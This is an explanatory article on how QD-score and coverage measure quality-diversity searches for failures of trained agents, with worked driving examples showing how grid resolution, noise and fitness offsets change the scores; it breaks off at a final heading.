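# QD-score and archive coverage in failure search, and how they depend on the division of descriptor space into cells

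## How a failure archive is scored

QD-score and archive coverage are two numbers that summarise the result of a quality-diversity (QD) search. Ordinary optimisation returns one best solution, whereas a quality-diversity search returns a collection of solutions that differ from one another and are each good of their kind. Most early applications were in robotics, where an engineer might want a robot to have many ways of walking in case a leg breaks. Since about 2020 researchers have also used the method to test trained agents, which are programs, such as driving systems and robot controllers, that have learned from data how to act. In these searches, a good solution is a test that the agent handles badly.

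The search stores its tests in an archive, a grid that holds at most one test per cell. Each cell represents a kind of situation or behaviour, such as "high speed, pedestrian close by". Coverage is the fraction of cells filled, and the QD-score is the sum of the best scores in the filled cells. Both numbers depend on the choice of cells, which causes much of the difficulty in comparing them.

### Why testers want varied failures

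Optimising for the single worst test tends to produce a useless one. In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) give the example of an assistive robotic arm whose user pushes the joystick the wrong way throughout, which is easy to find but unlikely to occur in the real world.

Maximizing the number of failures does not help much either, because a slight change to one failure often produces another just like it. Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021), in *DeepHyperion*, regard a test generator that keeps exposing the same problem as a waste of computing time. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, add that developers need varied failures to improve the agent and to judge the range of wrong decisions it can make. In their experiments on Bipedal Walker,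 a simulated two-legged robot that crosses ground with pits and stumps, a quality-diversity search found about 30% more failures than random testing when each ran 5,000 tests, but its failures did not occupy significantly more cells.

There is also some evidence that varied failures are more useful for repairing a model. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It compared a quality-diversity search with an optimiser that searched only for failures. On two of the three models, the optimiser found about as many difficult environments, but these clustered around a few configurations. The researchers then retrained each model on its own successful attempts in the environments from each search. Before retraining, OpenVLA-OFT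 succeeded in 46% of runs on a held-out set of the optimiser's environments. Retraining on the clustered environments raised this to 48%, while retraining on the varied ones raised it to 76%. On π0.5, however, training on the clustered environments gave the better result on the same kind of set, 69% against 58%.

### How MAP-Elites builds an archive

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) sets out the standard method, MAP-Elites, in full. Before the search starts, the tester must choose what may vary from test to test, which number the search should maximise (the fitness), and which measured features should sort the tests (the descriptors). All possible combinations of descriptor values make up the descriptor space, which the tester divides into cells.

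Nikolaidis (2024), in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, illustrates these choices with a robot that helps in a kitchen. Each test sets the positions of objects and the behaviour of a simulated person. The two descriptors are how rationally the person acts and the distance between pot and stove, and the fitness is the negative of the team's performance. Suppose the person forgets to pour the boiling water out of the pot and the stove is far from the pot. The robot reaches for the stove, hits the limit of its motors and drops the pot. This test belongs in the cell for low rationality and long distance, and has high fitness because the team failed.

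MAP-Elites begins with a batch of random tests, runs the agent on them and puts each into its cell. After that it repeats the following loop until it has used up its evaluation budget, the number of tests it may run:

1. Choose a filled cell at random and take the test stored there, called the elite.
2. Make a slightly altered copy of it. In a driving test, the pedestrian might step out two metres nearer to the car.
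3. Run the agent on the altered test.
4. Measure the descriptors and the fitness.
5. Find the cell to which the descriptors belong. If the cell is empty, store the test. If it already holds one, keep whichever has the higher fitness and discard the other.

Generating all the tests at random instead and sorting them afterwards would miss parts of descriptor space because, as Nikolaidis explains, random tests bunch together. If a descriptor is the average distance between the objects in a room, almost every random arrangement has about the same middling value, and arrangements with everything crammed together or spread to the walls almost never occur. Altering an elite near the edge of what the search has found so far can produce a test that lies a little further out, and Mouret and Clune suggest that a search can gradually reach the corners of the grid this way.

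In failure search, a filled cell does not necessarily contain a failure, because step 5 compares each test only with the one already in its cell. A test that the agent passed without trouble stays in the archive until a worse result lands in the same cell, and a severe crash is discarded if its cell already holds a worse one.

### The scores

Let N be the number of cells in the grid, V the number of filled cells, and F the number of cells that hold at least one test the agent failed. Let fᵢ be the fitness of the elite in filled cell i. Then:

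- visited coverage = V / N
- failure coverage = F / N
- QD-score = Σ fᵢ, summed over the V filled cells
- normalized QD-score = QD-score / N

An empty cell adds nothing to the QD-score. *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2023) makes this explicit by assigning empty cells a fitness of zero, which works as intended as long as fitness is never negative. The normalized QD-score also equals the visited coverage multiplied by the average fitness of the elites. A search can therefore raise it by reaching new cells or by finding worse failures in old ones, and readers cannot tell which happened from the score alone.

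"Coverage" with no qualifier usually means visited coverage. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) defines it in the usual way, as the fraction of cells populated, and uses it alongside the QD-score and the fitness of the best solution. This is reasonable enough for someone collecting robot gaits, since each filled cell at least holds a candidate gait. But a tester who reads coverage as a share of failures will overestimate what the search has found.

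Zohdinasab and colleagues tested a simulated car that has to keep to its lane, and sorted the tests by the car's average distance from the lane centre and by how much its steering varied. Their search filled 111.8 cells on average over ten runs, but only 53.4 of these contained a failure. Each of the others held the test in that cell in which the car came closest to leaving the lane. The search produced 183 failures in all, an average of between three and four per failing cell.

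Coverage of all visited cells and coverage of cells with failures need not increase together. On Lunar Lander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, Mazouni and colleagues found that MAP-Elites filled 14% more cells than random testing but 189% more cells with failures. In Taxi, where the agent drives around a grid to collect and deliver a passenger, it filled 7% more cells, with no significant difference in the number of cells with failures. Someone looking only at visited coverage would have missed most of the improvement on Lunar Lander and inferred an improvement in Taxi that the failure results don't support.

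Some archives admit only verified failures, as in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026), a study of models that grade chains of reasoning. Every filled cell then contains a failure, so the fraction of cells filled equals the fraction containing failures.

F, the number of failing cells, may depend on whether one counts only the final elites or every test the search ran. The two counts agree if failure means fitness above some threshold, because only a test of higher fitness can replace a failing one. But Mazouni and colleagues take a low total reward as the sign of a good test and judge failure separately, by whether the spacecraft crashed or left the screen. In a setup like theirs, a test that the agent passed with a very poor reward could replace one that it failed, so counting only the final elites could miss a failing cell.

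### A worked example

Suppose that a driving agent approaches a place where a pedestrian steps into the road. One descriptor is the speed of the car at that moment and the other is the distance between them. The tester divides each into four bands, which gives a 4 by 4 grid of 16 cells. Fitness is a severity score from 0 to 1, and a severity of at least 0.5 counts as a failure. After the search the archive holds six elites:

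| Distance to pedestrian | Under 20 km/h | 20–40 km/h | 40–60 km/h | 60–80 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | – | 0.6 | 0.9 | – |
| 10–20 m | – | – | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 20–30 m | – | – | – | 0.2 |
| 30–40 m | – | 0 | – | – |

Six of the 16 cells are filled, so visited coverage is 6/16, or 37.5%. Only the elites with severities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 are failures, so failure coverage is 3/16, or 18.75%. The QD-score is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0 = 2.8, and the normalized QD-score is 2.8/16 = 0.175. The elite with severity 0 counts towards visited coverage but adds nothing to the QD-score.

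If the next test has a severity of 0.1 and lands in an empty cell, visited coverage rises to 43.75% and the QD-score to 2.9, even though the search has found no new failure. If the test instead has a severity of 0.55 and lands in the cell that holds 0.3, visited coverage stays the same, but failure coverage rises to 25% and the QD-score to 3.05. A crash of severity 0.7 in the cell that already holds 0.9 changes none of the scores.

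The tests that the agent passed contributed 0.5 of the original 2.8. Summing only the failures gives 2.3, or about 0.144 per cell. Leaving out the passed tests can reverse a comparison between archives. A second archive with a harmless test of severity 0.2 in each of the 16 cells has a visited coverage of 100% and a QD-score of 3.2, so it beats the first archive on both measures even though it contains no failures. When only failures are summed, the second archive scores 0 and the first scores 2.3.

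One weakness of the failures-only sum is that it depends on the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the first archive's sum from 2.3 to 1.7, while its ordinary QD-score remains 2.8. The sum also ignores near misses, which a tester may well want to know about.

Zhao and colleagues use a different method to get something close to a failures-only sum. They run the robot four times in each environment and use the share of failed runs as fitness, so an environment in which it never fails adds nothing. They also set the fitness to zero when all four runs fail, because they need some successful runs for retraining. A cell can therefore contribute at most 0.75. A cell in which the robot fails every time adds nothing, just like an empty one, so a zero in the archive does not show that the robot is safe there.

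### Where the measures come from

Mouret and Clune judged search methods by four measures, three of which use the cells of the grid. The fourth, global performance, is the best fitness a run found divided by the best possible or, if that is unknown, by the best that any run found. Global reliability is an average over every cell that any run of any method has filled. Each cell contributes the fitness of the run's elite there divided by the best fitness on record for that cell, or 0 if the run left it empty. Precision is the same average over only the cells that the run itself filled. Coverage measures how many cells the run filled, regardless of fitness.

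Their coverage, however, divides V by an estimate of the number of cells that can be filled, rather than by N. Some combinations of height and weight may be impossible for a robot, and a search should not be penalized for leaving those cells empty. The true number was unknown for their problems, so they estimated it by counting the cells that at least one run of any method had filled.

This changes the figures a good deal. Suppose that all the runs in a study of the driving agent have between them filled 10 of the 16 cells, and that the worst test on record in each of the ten has severity 1. The six elites above then score as follows:

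| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Global performance | 0.9 / 1 | 0.9 |
| Global reliability | 2.8 / 10 | 0.28 |
| Precision | 2.8 / 6 | 0.47 |
| Coverage, as Mouret and Clune define it | 6 / 10 | 60% |

The archive that had a visited coverage of 37.5% now has a coverage of 60%. If somebody adds another method to the study and it reaches two new cells, the archive's coverage falls to 50%, although its contents have not changed.

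A search can also score high on precision by testing only a few cells. In an experiment with simulated soft robots, MAP-Elites did significantly better than two conventional evolutionary algorithms on global reliability and coverage, but significantly worse on precision. Mouret and Clune suggest this was probably because the conventional algorithms had concentrated all their tests in very few cells. They called the data preliminary, but the explanation does not depend on the exact numbers.

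*Confronting The Challenge Of Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and colleagues, 2015) introduced the name QD-score. Pugh and colleagues wanted to compare MAP-Elites, which sorts candidates into a grid of cells, with methods that have no grid. The main rival at the time was novelty search with local competition, which rewards a candidate for being far from its predecessors in descriptor space and for outperforming its nearest neighbours. They therefore applied one grid to the results of every method and added up the best fitness in each cell.

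The QD-score is closely related to global reliability. If the best recorded fitness is 1 in every cell, and some run has filled all N cells, global reliability equals the normalized QD-score. Global reliability requires the results of every other run in the study, whereas anyone can compute a run's QD-score from its own tests, and the score doesn't change when another run is added. However, the QD-score is in the units of the fitness, so a score of 2.8 means little without the number of cells and the highest possible severity.

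Testers of trained agents have adopted both the scores and the shared grid. Mazouni and colleagues counted filled and failing cells on the regular grid of MAP-Elites for all four of their methods. These included random testing and MDPFuzz, a tool that looks for unfamiliar sequences of states and uses no grid of its own.

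## What counting alone shows about the number and range of cells

A shared grid lets a study compare methods that have no grid of their own, but somebody still has to choose that grid. Much of the effect of the choice follows from arithmetic. Take the log of a finished search, which lists the descriptors and fitness of every test, and sort the same tests into one grid after another. The agent does not run again, so any change in the scores comes from the grid. (A search such as MAP-Elites would also have chosen different tests on a different grid, but only experiments can measure that.)

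### Splitting every cell

Suppose the tester splits every cell into m equal parts, so that N cells become mN. A filled cell contains at least one test, and that test must lie in one of the parts. Each filled cell therefore yields at least one filled part and at most m, while an empty cell yields none. If V is the number of filled cells before the split and V′ the number after it, then

V ≤ V′ ≤ mV

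Dividing by the new total of mN cells gives a new coverage between V/(mN) and V/N. Coverage therefore never rises, even though the number of filled cells never falls. The same holds for failure coverage, because the argument also applies to the failed tests alone.

For the QD-score, suppose that fitness is never negative. The elite of filled cell i, with fitness fᵢ, lies in one of the parts, and no test there can beat it because no test in the whole cell did. Every other part contributes something between 0 and fᵢ. The old cell therefore contributes at least fᵢ and at most m·fᵢ after the split. Summing over all the filled cells, with S and S′ for the QD-score before and after, gives

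S ≤ S′ ≤ mS

If each of N cells is split into m smaller cells and no fitness value is negative, the new QD-score, S′, cannot be lower than the old score, S, and the normalized QD-score, S′/(mN), cannot be higher than its old value, S/N. These limits can fail when fitness is negative. If one cell holds tests of fitness 0.5 and −0.4 and the split separates them, the cell's contribution to the QD-score drops from 0.5 to 0.1.

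The six elites of the driving example show the size of the effect. Suppose that they are the only tests in the log, and that the tester merges the 16 cells into four or into one, or splits them into 64:

| Grid | Filled cells | Visited coverage | Failure coverage | QD-score | Normalized QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 100% | 50% | 1.7 | 0.425 |
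| 4 × 4 | 6 | 37.5% | 18.75% | 2.8 | 0.175 |
| 8 × 8 | 6 | 9.4% | 4.7% | 2.8 | 0.044 |

With a single cell, the QD-score is the fitness of the worst failure. On a grid so fine that no two tests share a cell, it is the sum of the fitnesses of all tests in the log. The normalized score also depends on the grid. Here, going from four cells to 16 raises the QD-score by 65% but lowers the normalized score by 59%.

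The proof covers only grids that nest inside one another. Suppose a descriptor runs from 0 to 1 and two tests lie at 0.2 and 0.4. With two equal cells, both tests lie in the lower half and coverage is 50%. With three, they lie in different thirds and coverage rises to 67%. The proof also requires every cell to split into the same number of parts. If one of two cells is filled and only that cell is split into three parts, each containing a test, coverage rises from 50% to 75%.

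Recounting on a finer grid requires the full log. The final archive lacks the tests that lost to an elite, and some of those would have filled separate cells on the finer grid. Merging cells requires only the final archive, since the best test in a merged cell is the best of the old elites.

Conservation biologists face the same problem when they map a species. They lay a grid over the map, count the cells in which someone has recorded the species, and add up the areas of those cells to get its "area of occupancy". The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) gives the example, in its *Red List Guidelines* (2025), of a species that occupies ten cells of one square unit each. As the side of the cells doubles repeatedly, the number of occupied cells falls from 10 to 6, 3 and finally 1, while the area rises from 10 to 24, 48, 64, 256 and 1,024 square units. A small area counts as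 a sign of extinction risk, so a finer grid makes the same species look more threatened. IUCN therefore requires cells of 2 by 2 km for every species. This works because a kilometre is the same length everywhere. Agent testers have no common unit, since one study may sort its tests by speed and another by how much the steering varies.

### How far a test budget goes

Each test lies in exactly one cell, so n tests fill at most n cells, and coverage of an archive with N cells cannot exceed n/N. When coverage is near this limit, the number of filled cells mostly reflects the number of tests. Iankoshvili and Tarkhnishvili (2026), in *Estimating Area of Occupancy From Incomplete Occurrence Records*, counted the records of 13 snake species in Georgia on grids with cells from 1 to 25 km wide. On the 2 km grid, 162 records of the smooth snake occupied 148 cells, and 163 records of the dice snake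 occupied 151. Almost every record added a cell, so at this resolution the counts depend more on how many snakes people reported than on where the snakes live.

Random testing gives a useful reference point. Suppose that each test is equally likely to land in any of the N cells, whatever the other tests did. One test misses a given cell with probability 1 − 1/N, and all n tests miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)ⁿ. Every cell has the same chance of being filled, so this chance is also the expected coverage:

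expected coverage = 1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−n/N)

The approximation holds for large grids and depends only on the number of tests per cell. For 5,000 tests, the budget that Mazouni and colleagues gave each method on Bipedal Walker, the formula gives:

| Cells | Tests per cell | Highest possible coverage | Expected coverage | Expected filled cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 12.5 | 100% | about 100% | 400 |
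| 2,500 | 2 | 100% | 86% | 2,162 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 50% | 39% | 3,935 |
| 250,000 | 0.02 | 2% | 2% | 4,950 |

The same random tests can thus have a coverage of 100% or 2%, depending on the number of cells. Coverage also barely distinguishes a good search from a random one at either end of the table. With 400 cells, the random tests fill every cell, and with 250,000, they fill 99% as many as a search that never hits the same cell twice. The gap is widest when there are as many cells as tests. Random tests then fill about 63% of the cells, and a search that never repeats a cell fills 58% more cells than they do. No search can beat uniformly random tests by a larger factor at any resolution.

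Real random tests seldom spread so evenly, as Nikolaidis's example of objects in a room showed. Uneven chances lower the expected coverage, because an extra test in a likely cell adds less than one fewer test in an unlikely cell takes away. A search that moves towards the unlikely cells can then beat random testing by far more than 58%. A tester who knows only n and N can still use the formula as a check. If a method covers 2% of 250,000 cells after 5,000 tests, it has done about as well as the budget allows, but covering 2% of 400 cells with the same number of tests would be a very poor result.

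### Two searches that change places

Splitting cells never lowers the number of cells that either of two searches fills, but the two numbers can grow at different rates. A finer grid can therefore change which search fills more cells.

In an example with a single descriptor, search A finds 40 failures evenly spaced over the first quarter of the range, and search B finds 10 evenly spaced over the whole range.

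| Cells | A fills | B fills | Coverage of A | Coverage of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 25% | 100% |
| 10 | 3 | 10 | 30% | 100% |
| 40 | 10 | 10 | 25% | 25% |
| 100 | 25 | 10 | 25% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 10 | 4% | 1% |

B leads on the coarse grids because its failures are more spread out, and A leads on the fine ones because it found more failures. With 1,000 cells, no two failures share a cell, so each search fills as many cells as it has failures, 40 for A and 10 for B. If every failure has a severity of 1, the QD-score equals the number of filled cells, so the lead switches from B to A in the same way. Dividing by the number of cells does not change which search leads, because that number is the same for both searches in each row.

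Which ranking is more useful depends on how different two failures must be for a developer to count them as separate problems. Suppose the descriptor is impact speed, from 0 to 80 km/h. A's failures are then half a kilometre per hour apart, and few engineers would regard them as 40 different ones. A fine grid makes more sense when the agent's behaviour changes abruptly along the descriptor. Similarly, Keil, Wölke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Problems of geometry, sampling, and scale in gridded biodiversity data* that no cell size is correct for measuring biodiversity, and that coarse and fine grids carry different information.

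If one search fills every cell that the other fills on a fine grid, and has an elite at least as fit in each, merging those cells into larger ones cannot reverse their ranking. A tester with both archives can check whether this condition holds. In the example neither search meets it, since on the finest grid B has failures in the upper three quarters of the range and A has none there.

### Cells that no test can reach

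A cell may stay empty because the search has missed it or because no test can fall in it, as with the impossible combinations of height and weight that Mouret and Clune mention. Suppose a driving agent never goes faster than 60 km/h. On the 4 by 4 grid with speeds up to 80 km/h, no test can reach four of the 16 cells, so visited coverage cannot exceed 75%.

In practice it is hard to tell whether a cell is empty because no solution falls in it or because the search missed one that does. *A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms* (Engebråten, Moen and colleagues, 2020) used MAP-Elites to find controllers for a swarm of simulated drones. Its three descriptors measured how often the swarm visited each part of an area, how much ground its radio network covered, and how much its estimates of a transmitter's position varied. Dividing these into 10, 100 and 10 bands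 gave a grid of 10,000 cells. Each run tried 40,000 controllers, enough to fill 98% of the grid if they had landed uniformly at random. Over eight runs, the search filled an average of 20.3%. The shortfall shows that controllers do not spread evenly over the grid, but not how many of the empty cells a better search could have filled.

Large cells also hide part of the unreachable space, because one reachable point is enough to make a whole cell fillable. Keil and colleagues give an example from a European bird atlas, where the only land in one cell of about 2,500 km² is the island of Ibiza, which takes up 23% of it. Smaller cells would follow the coast more closely and leave the rest as sea. Similarly, as the cells of a descriptor space shrink, the share of cells that can be filled falls towards the share of the space that the agent can reach.

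That true share may be zero. Suppose a tester sorts one-minute driving tests by the car's average speed and the distance it covers. Because every test lasts the same time, distance is proportional to speed, and every possible result lies on one straight line. On a grid with k bands for each descriptor, the line runs along the diagonal and passes through k of the k² cells. Even an unlimited search then has a coverage of 1/k, which is 10% with 10 bands, 1% with 100 and 0.1% with 1,000. Similarly, a surface in a space of three descriptors passes through roughly k² of the k³ cells. In general, if the reachable behaviour has d dimensions and there are D descriptors, the highest possible coverage is roughly proportional to k^(d−D).

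Few testers would choose two descriptors tied together so exactly, but many descriptors are strongly correlated, and their results form a narrow band around a curve. With an unlimited number of tests, coverage falls as the cells shrink, much as it would for the curve itself, and levels off only when the cells are narrower than the band. If the number of tests is fixed, coverage keeps falling towards zero, because n tests can fill at most n of the N cells.

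Dividing each of D descriptors into k bands gives k^D cells. With ten bands each, two descriptors give 100 cells, four give 10,000 and six give a million, so 5,000 tests can cover at most 100%, 50% and 0.5% of the cells, respectively. On a fixed log, adding a descriptor with k bands splits every cell into k parts, so, by the earlier proof, the number of filled cells cannot fall and coverage cannot rise.

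Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016), in *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites*, noted that researchers had used MAP-Elites with only two to six descriptors because of this growth. They proposed dividing the space into a chosen number of irregular cells instead. They didn't use coverage or QD-score to judge the results, because both depend on the descriptor space and how it is divided, and they wanted to compare spaces ranging from two to 1,000 dimensions.

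Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025) point out in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* that if the number of cells is fixed, the cells become very large as descriptors are added. If 10,000 cells were all cubes of the same size, each would span 1% of the range of each descriptor in two dimensions, 10% in four and 40% in ten. In ten dimensions, two failures in the same cell could therefore differ a great deal on every descriptor.

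### Limits and borders

A grid needs a lowest and a highest value for each descriptor. Testers can fix these limits in advance. They can also take them from the results, but then a single test can change the whole grid.

Suppose that a search has found 40 crashes with impact speeds of 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 79 km/h. The range runs from 0 to 80 km/h in ten bands of 8 km/h, all of them filled. The next test, perhaps because of a fault in the simulator, produces a crash at 159 km/h. The tester can deal with it in several ways:

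| Treatment of the crash at 159 km/h | Cells | Filled cells | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard it | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Put it in the top band | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Stretch the ten bands to cover 0–160 km/h | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Add ten more bands of 8 km/h | 20 | 11 | 55% |

Stretching the bands doubles their width, so the 40 earlier crashes now fall in the lower five and the new one is alone in the top band. The search has found one more failure, but its coverage has dropped by 40 percentage points. The drop can be larger with two descriptors. If one result doubles both ranges, a full 10 by 10 grid drops to 26 filled cells, 25 for the old results and one for the new.

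The other two treatments keep coverage at 100% but lose information. Discarding the crash hides a failure that may be real. Putting it in the top band groups it with crashes at 73 to 79 km/h, and if it is the most severe, it becomes the elite that represents them all. If the top band had been empty, the crash would also have filled a cell for a speed range in which the search had found nothing.

Limits that are too narrow can make a search look more thorough than it is. If the tester had set the range to 0–40 km/h, kept ten bands, and discarded everything above that range, coverage would still be 100% even though half of the original 40 crashes were missing.

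The number of filled cells also depends on where the borders lie. With bands of 20 km/h, crashes at 39 and 41 km/h count as two kinds of failure, while crashes at 41 and 59 km/h count as one. A cluster of almost identical failures normally fills one cell, but it can fill two if it sits on a border. With D descriptors, a cluster at a corner where cells meet can fill 2^D cells, which is four for two descriptors and 64 for six. In the two-search example, search A filled three of ten cells, or 30%, although its failures took up only a quarter of the range.

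Geographers call this dependence on the size, shape and position of the units the "modifiable areal unit problem". In *Refining area of occupancy to address the modifiable areal unit problem*, Moat, Bachman and colleagues (2018) shifted and rotated grids over simulated points and real plant records, and found that a species' area of occupancy could vary by up to 80%. For random points, the number of occupied cells varied most at about 1.21 points per cell. With 5,000 tests, that ratio gives about 4,100 cells, close to the 5,000 at which coverage best separates a good search from a random one. The grids most useful for comparing searches may therefore also be the most sensitive to where their borders lie, although real tests are not random points.

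If shifting the grid changes a species' measured area, the IUCN tells assessors to use the smallest value, which is cautious because a small area indicates a higher risk of extinction. Keil and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with shifted grids and avoiding general conclusions if the pattern changes considerably. Testers could easily repeat their counts this way, since recounting a log on 100 shifted grids requires no new tests.

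### When the same test lands in different cells

So far each test has had one fixed place in descriptor space. Many simulators add some randomness, for instance to a sensor reading or a robot's starting position, so repeating a test gives slightly different descriptors and may put it in a different cell.

Let w be the width of a cell along one descriptor and s the standard deviation of the noise, with s much smaller than w. Call the cell that contains the test's average descriptor its home cell. If a run shifts the descriptor by a distance δ, the run leaves the home cell only when the average lies within δ of the border on that side. For averages spread evenly across the cell, the probability of this is δ/w. Normally distributed noise shifts the descriptor by √(2/π)·s, or about 0.8s, on average. For each descriptor, therefore,

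probability of leaving the home cell ≈ 0.8 s/w

The probability is higher, about 1.1 s/w, that two single runs land in different cells, because both of them contain noise.

In *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023), Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues used a 32 by 32 grid for the position of a simulated robot arm's tip and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each coordinate. If each coordinate runs from 0 to 1, the noise moves a run out of its original cell with a probability of about 26% along each axis, or 45% along at least one of them. The probability of leaving along at least one axis would be 24% on a 16 by 16 grid and 73% on a 64 by 64 grid.

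Narrow cells also allow one failure to fill many cells. Suppose a crash test has an average impact speed of 40 km/h with a standard deviation of 1 km/h, and the search runs it 1,000 times. With a 20 km/h band centred on 40, all the runs land in one cell. With bands of 1 km/h they fill about seven, and with bands of 0.1 km/h nearly sixty. MAP-Elites rarely repeats a test exactly, but it makes thousands of slightly altered copies, which can spread in much the same way. Coverage is overstated most when the reachable behaviour lies on a curve. Noise thickens the curve into a strip, so as the cells narrow, the share that a long search can fill levels off instead of continuing to fall towards zero.

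The rule that only a better test may replace an elite makes the problem worse. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that walks fast on four legs, but which a faulty sensor once records as walking on three. The robot takes the cell for three-legged walking and keeps it, because no robot that really walks on three legs is as fast. An empty cell is even easier to take, since the archive stores the first test that lands there.

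Engebråten and colleagues measured how many cells stay filled when the stored controllers are run again. One search ran each controller once and filled 2,937 of the 10,000 cells. After they ran each stored controller 100 more times and sorted the controllers again by the averages, only 700 cells remained filled. Another search, which ran each controller ten times before storing it, filled 1,841 cells, of which 743 remained. The first search filled 60% more cells than the second before the repeated runs, but slightly fewer after them. The fitness was calculated directly from the controller's settings and had no noise, so the loss was entirely due to the descriptors. The 700 cells are not an estimate of how many the swarm can reach, because they did not search again after the re-evaluation to fill the gaps.

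Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, turn this kind of check into a score. They run each elite 512 more times and take the median of its fitness and of each descriptor. They chose 512 because more runs hardly improved the estimates. They then place the elites in an empty grid according to these medians and keep the best one in each cell. The new archive's QD-score is the "corrected QD-score". The "QD-score loss" is the relative difference between the original and corrected scores, (QD-score − corrected QD-score) / QD-score.

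Flageat and Cully compared MAP-Elites with several methods designed for noisy problems, and with a version that generates every candidate at random, on a robot arm and three walking robots. MAP-Elites consistently had the largest QD-score loss. Even the random version had a significantly smaller loss than MAP-Elites on three of the four tasks, and on a two-legged walker it also had a higher corrected QD-score. Flageat and Cully attribute the large losses to MAP-Elites repeatedly evaluating similar candidates until one gets a lucky result.

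On a two-legged walking task, Grillotti and colleagues estimated how likely each elite in the corrected archive was to land in its own cell again. For MAP-Elites, on a grid of 1,024 cells, the probabilities added up to about 20, which is the number of elites expected to return to their cells if each were run once more. For their own method, which adjusts elites so that they stay in their cells, the sum was about 634.

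A corrected score still depends on the number, range and position of the cells, because the elites go back into a grid. Correcting the score for a full archive of 1,024 cells, with 512 runs of each elite, also takes more than 520,000 runs, about a hundred times a budget of 5,000 tests. Flageat and Cully leave these runs out of the search budget and use fast simulators that run many evaluations in parallel. A tester with a detailed driving simulator may not have that capacity.

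In failure search, using the median also excludes failures that occur in fewer than half of a test's runs. If a test causes a crash in 30% of its runs and has a severity of 0 in the rest, its median severity is 0 and it is not counted as a failure. Such a crash is still a serious fault, so a tester would do better to use the average severity or the share of failed runs.

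## Offsets and normalization of fitness

The QD-score depends on the fitness scale as well as on the grid. An empty cell adds zero to the sum, so filling it raises the score only if the new elite has a fitness above zero. Kent, Branke and colleagues (2022) note in *A Discretization-free Metric for Assessing Quality Diversity Algorithms* that the QD-score implicitly assumes that the lowest fitness is zero. Many fitness measures break this assumption. For example, Flageat, Allard and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning*, score walking robots by a survival bonus minus motor torque, so a robot that uses enough torque has a negative fitness.

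Suppose an engineer wants gaits that use little energy and sets the fitness to minus the energy used. Early in the search, 100 filled cells with an average fitness of −10 give a QD-score of −1,000. Better gaits then raise the average to −5 and the score to −500. If the search then fills another 100 cells with an average fitness of −8, the score falls to −1,300. This is lower than the first score, even though the archive has doubled in size and no cell has got worse. All three scores are also lower than that of an empty archive, which is zero.

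LemonPi, a user of the Python library pyribs, reported in a feature request titled *Adjustments to use negative objectives (cost)?* that when fitness is a negative cost, the QD-score begins at zero, drops to a large negative number and then slowly rises. The usual remedy is an offset, a constant large enough to make every elite's fitness zero or more.

### How an offset changes a ranking

Let S be the sum of the elites' fitness and V the number of filled cells. An offset b adds b once for each filled cell:

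QD-score with offset = Σ (fᵢ + b) = S + bV

Adding an offset b to every fitness value likewise raises the normalized QD-score by b times the visited coverage. The larger the offset, the more the score behaves like a count of filled cells.

Suppose archive A has 100 filled cells and a fitness sum of 90, and archive B has 160 filled cells and a sum of 80. The average fitness of the elites is 0.9 in A and 0.5 in B.

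| Offset b | Score of A | Score of B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 80 | A |
| 1/6 | 106.7 | 106.7 | tie |
| 1 | 190 | 240 | B |
| 10 | 1,090 | 1,680 | B |

The tie comes from solving 90 + 100b = 80 + 160b. For any two archives that differ in their number of filled cells, the crossover is at

b = (S_A − S_B) / (V_B − V_A)

As the offset b grows, the ratio of B's score to A's approaches 1.6, the ratio of their filled cells. A positive offset cannot change which archive scores higher if one archive has both the higher sum and more filled cells, or if both have the same number of filled cells.

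AIhub's *Benchmarking quality diversity algorithms on neuroevolution for reinforcement learning* (2022) notes that a large population of poor agents can have the same QD-score as a small population of good ones. Archives A and B are such a pair at an offset of 1/6. To tell such archives apart, Flageat and colleagues plot an "archive profile", which shows the number of elites with at least a given fitness against that fitness. The area under this curve is the QD-score, apart from a constant factor. An offset of b extends the curve to the left by b. All V elites count there, so the area grows by bV. For the six elites of the driving example, the area from 0 upwards is 2.8. Starting at −0.5 adds 0.5 × 6 and gives 5.8, although the archive is the same.

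In failure search, the offset is also added to the QD-score for each cell holding a test that the agent passed. Suppose one archive holds three crashes, each of severity 0.9, and another holds ten passed tests of severity 0. Without an offset, they score 2.7 and 0. With an offset of 1, they score 5.7 and 10. Any offset above about 0.39 gives the archive without failures the higher score.

The offset affects only the QD-score. MAP-Elites compares each test with the elite in the same cell, and adding the same constant to the fitness of both doesn't change which one it keeps. If a paper gives the offset b and the number of filled cells V, a reader can therefore remove the offset by subtracting bV from the score, or replace it with another.

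### Conventions in libraries and papers

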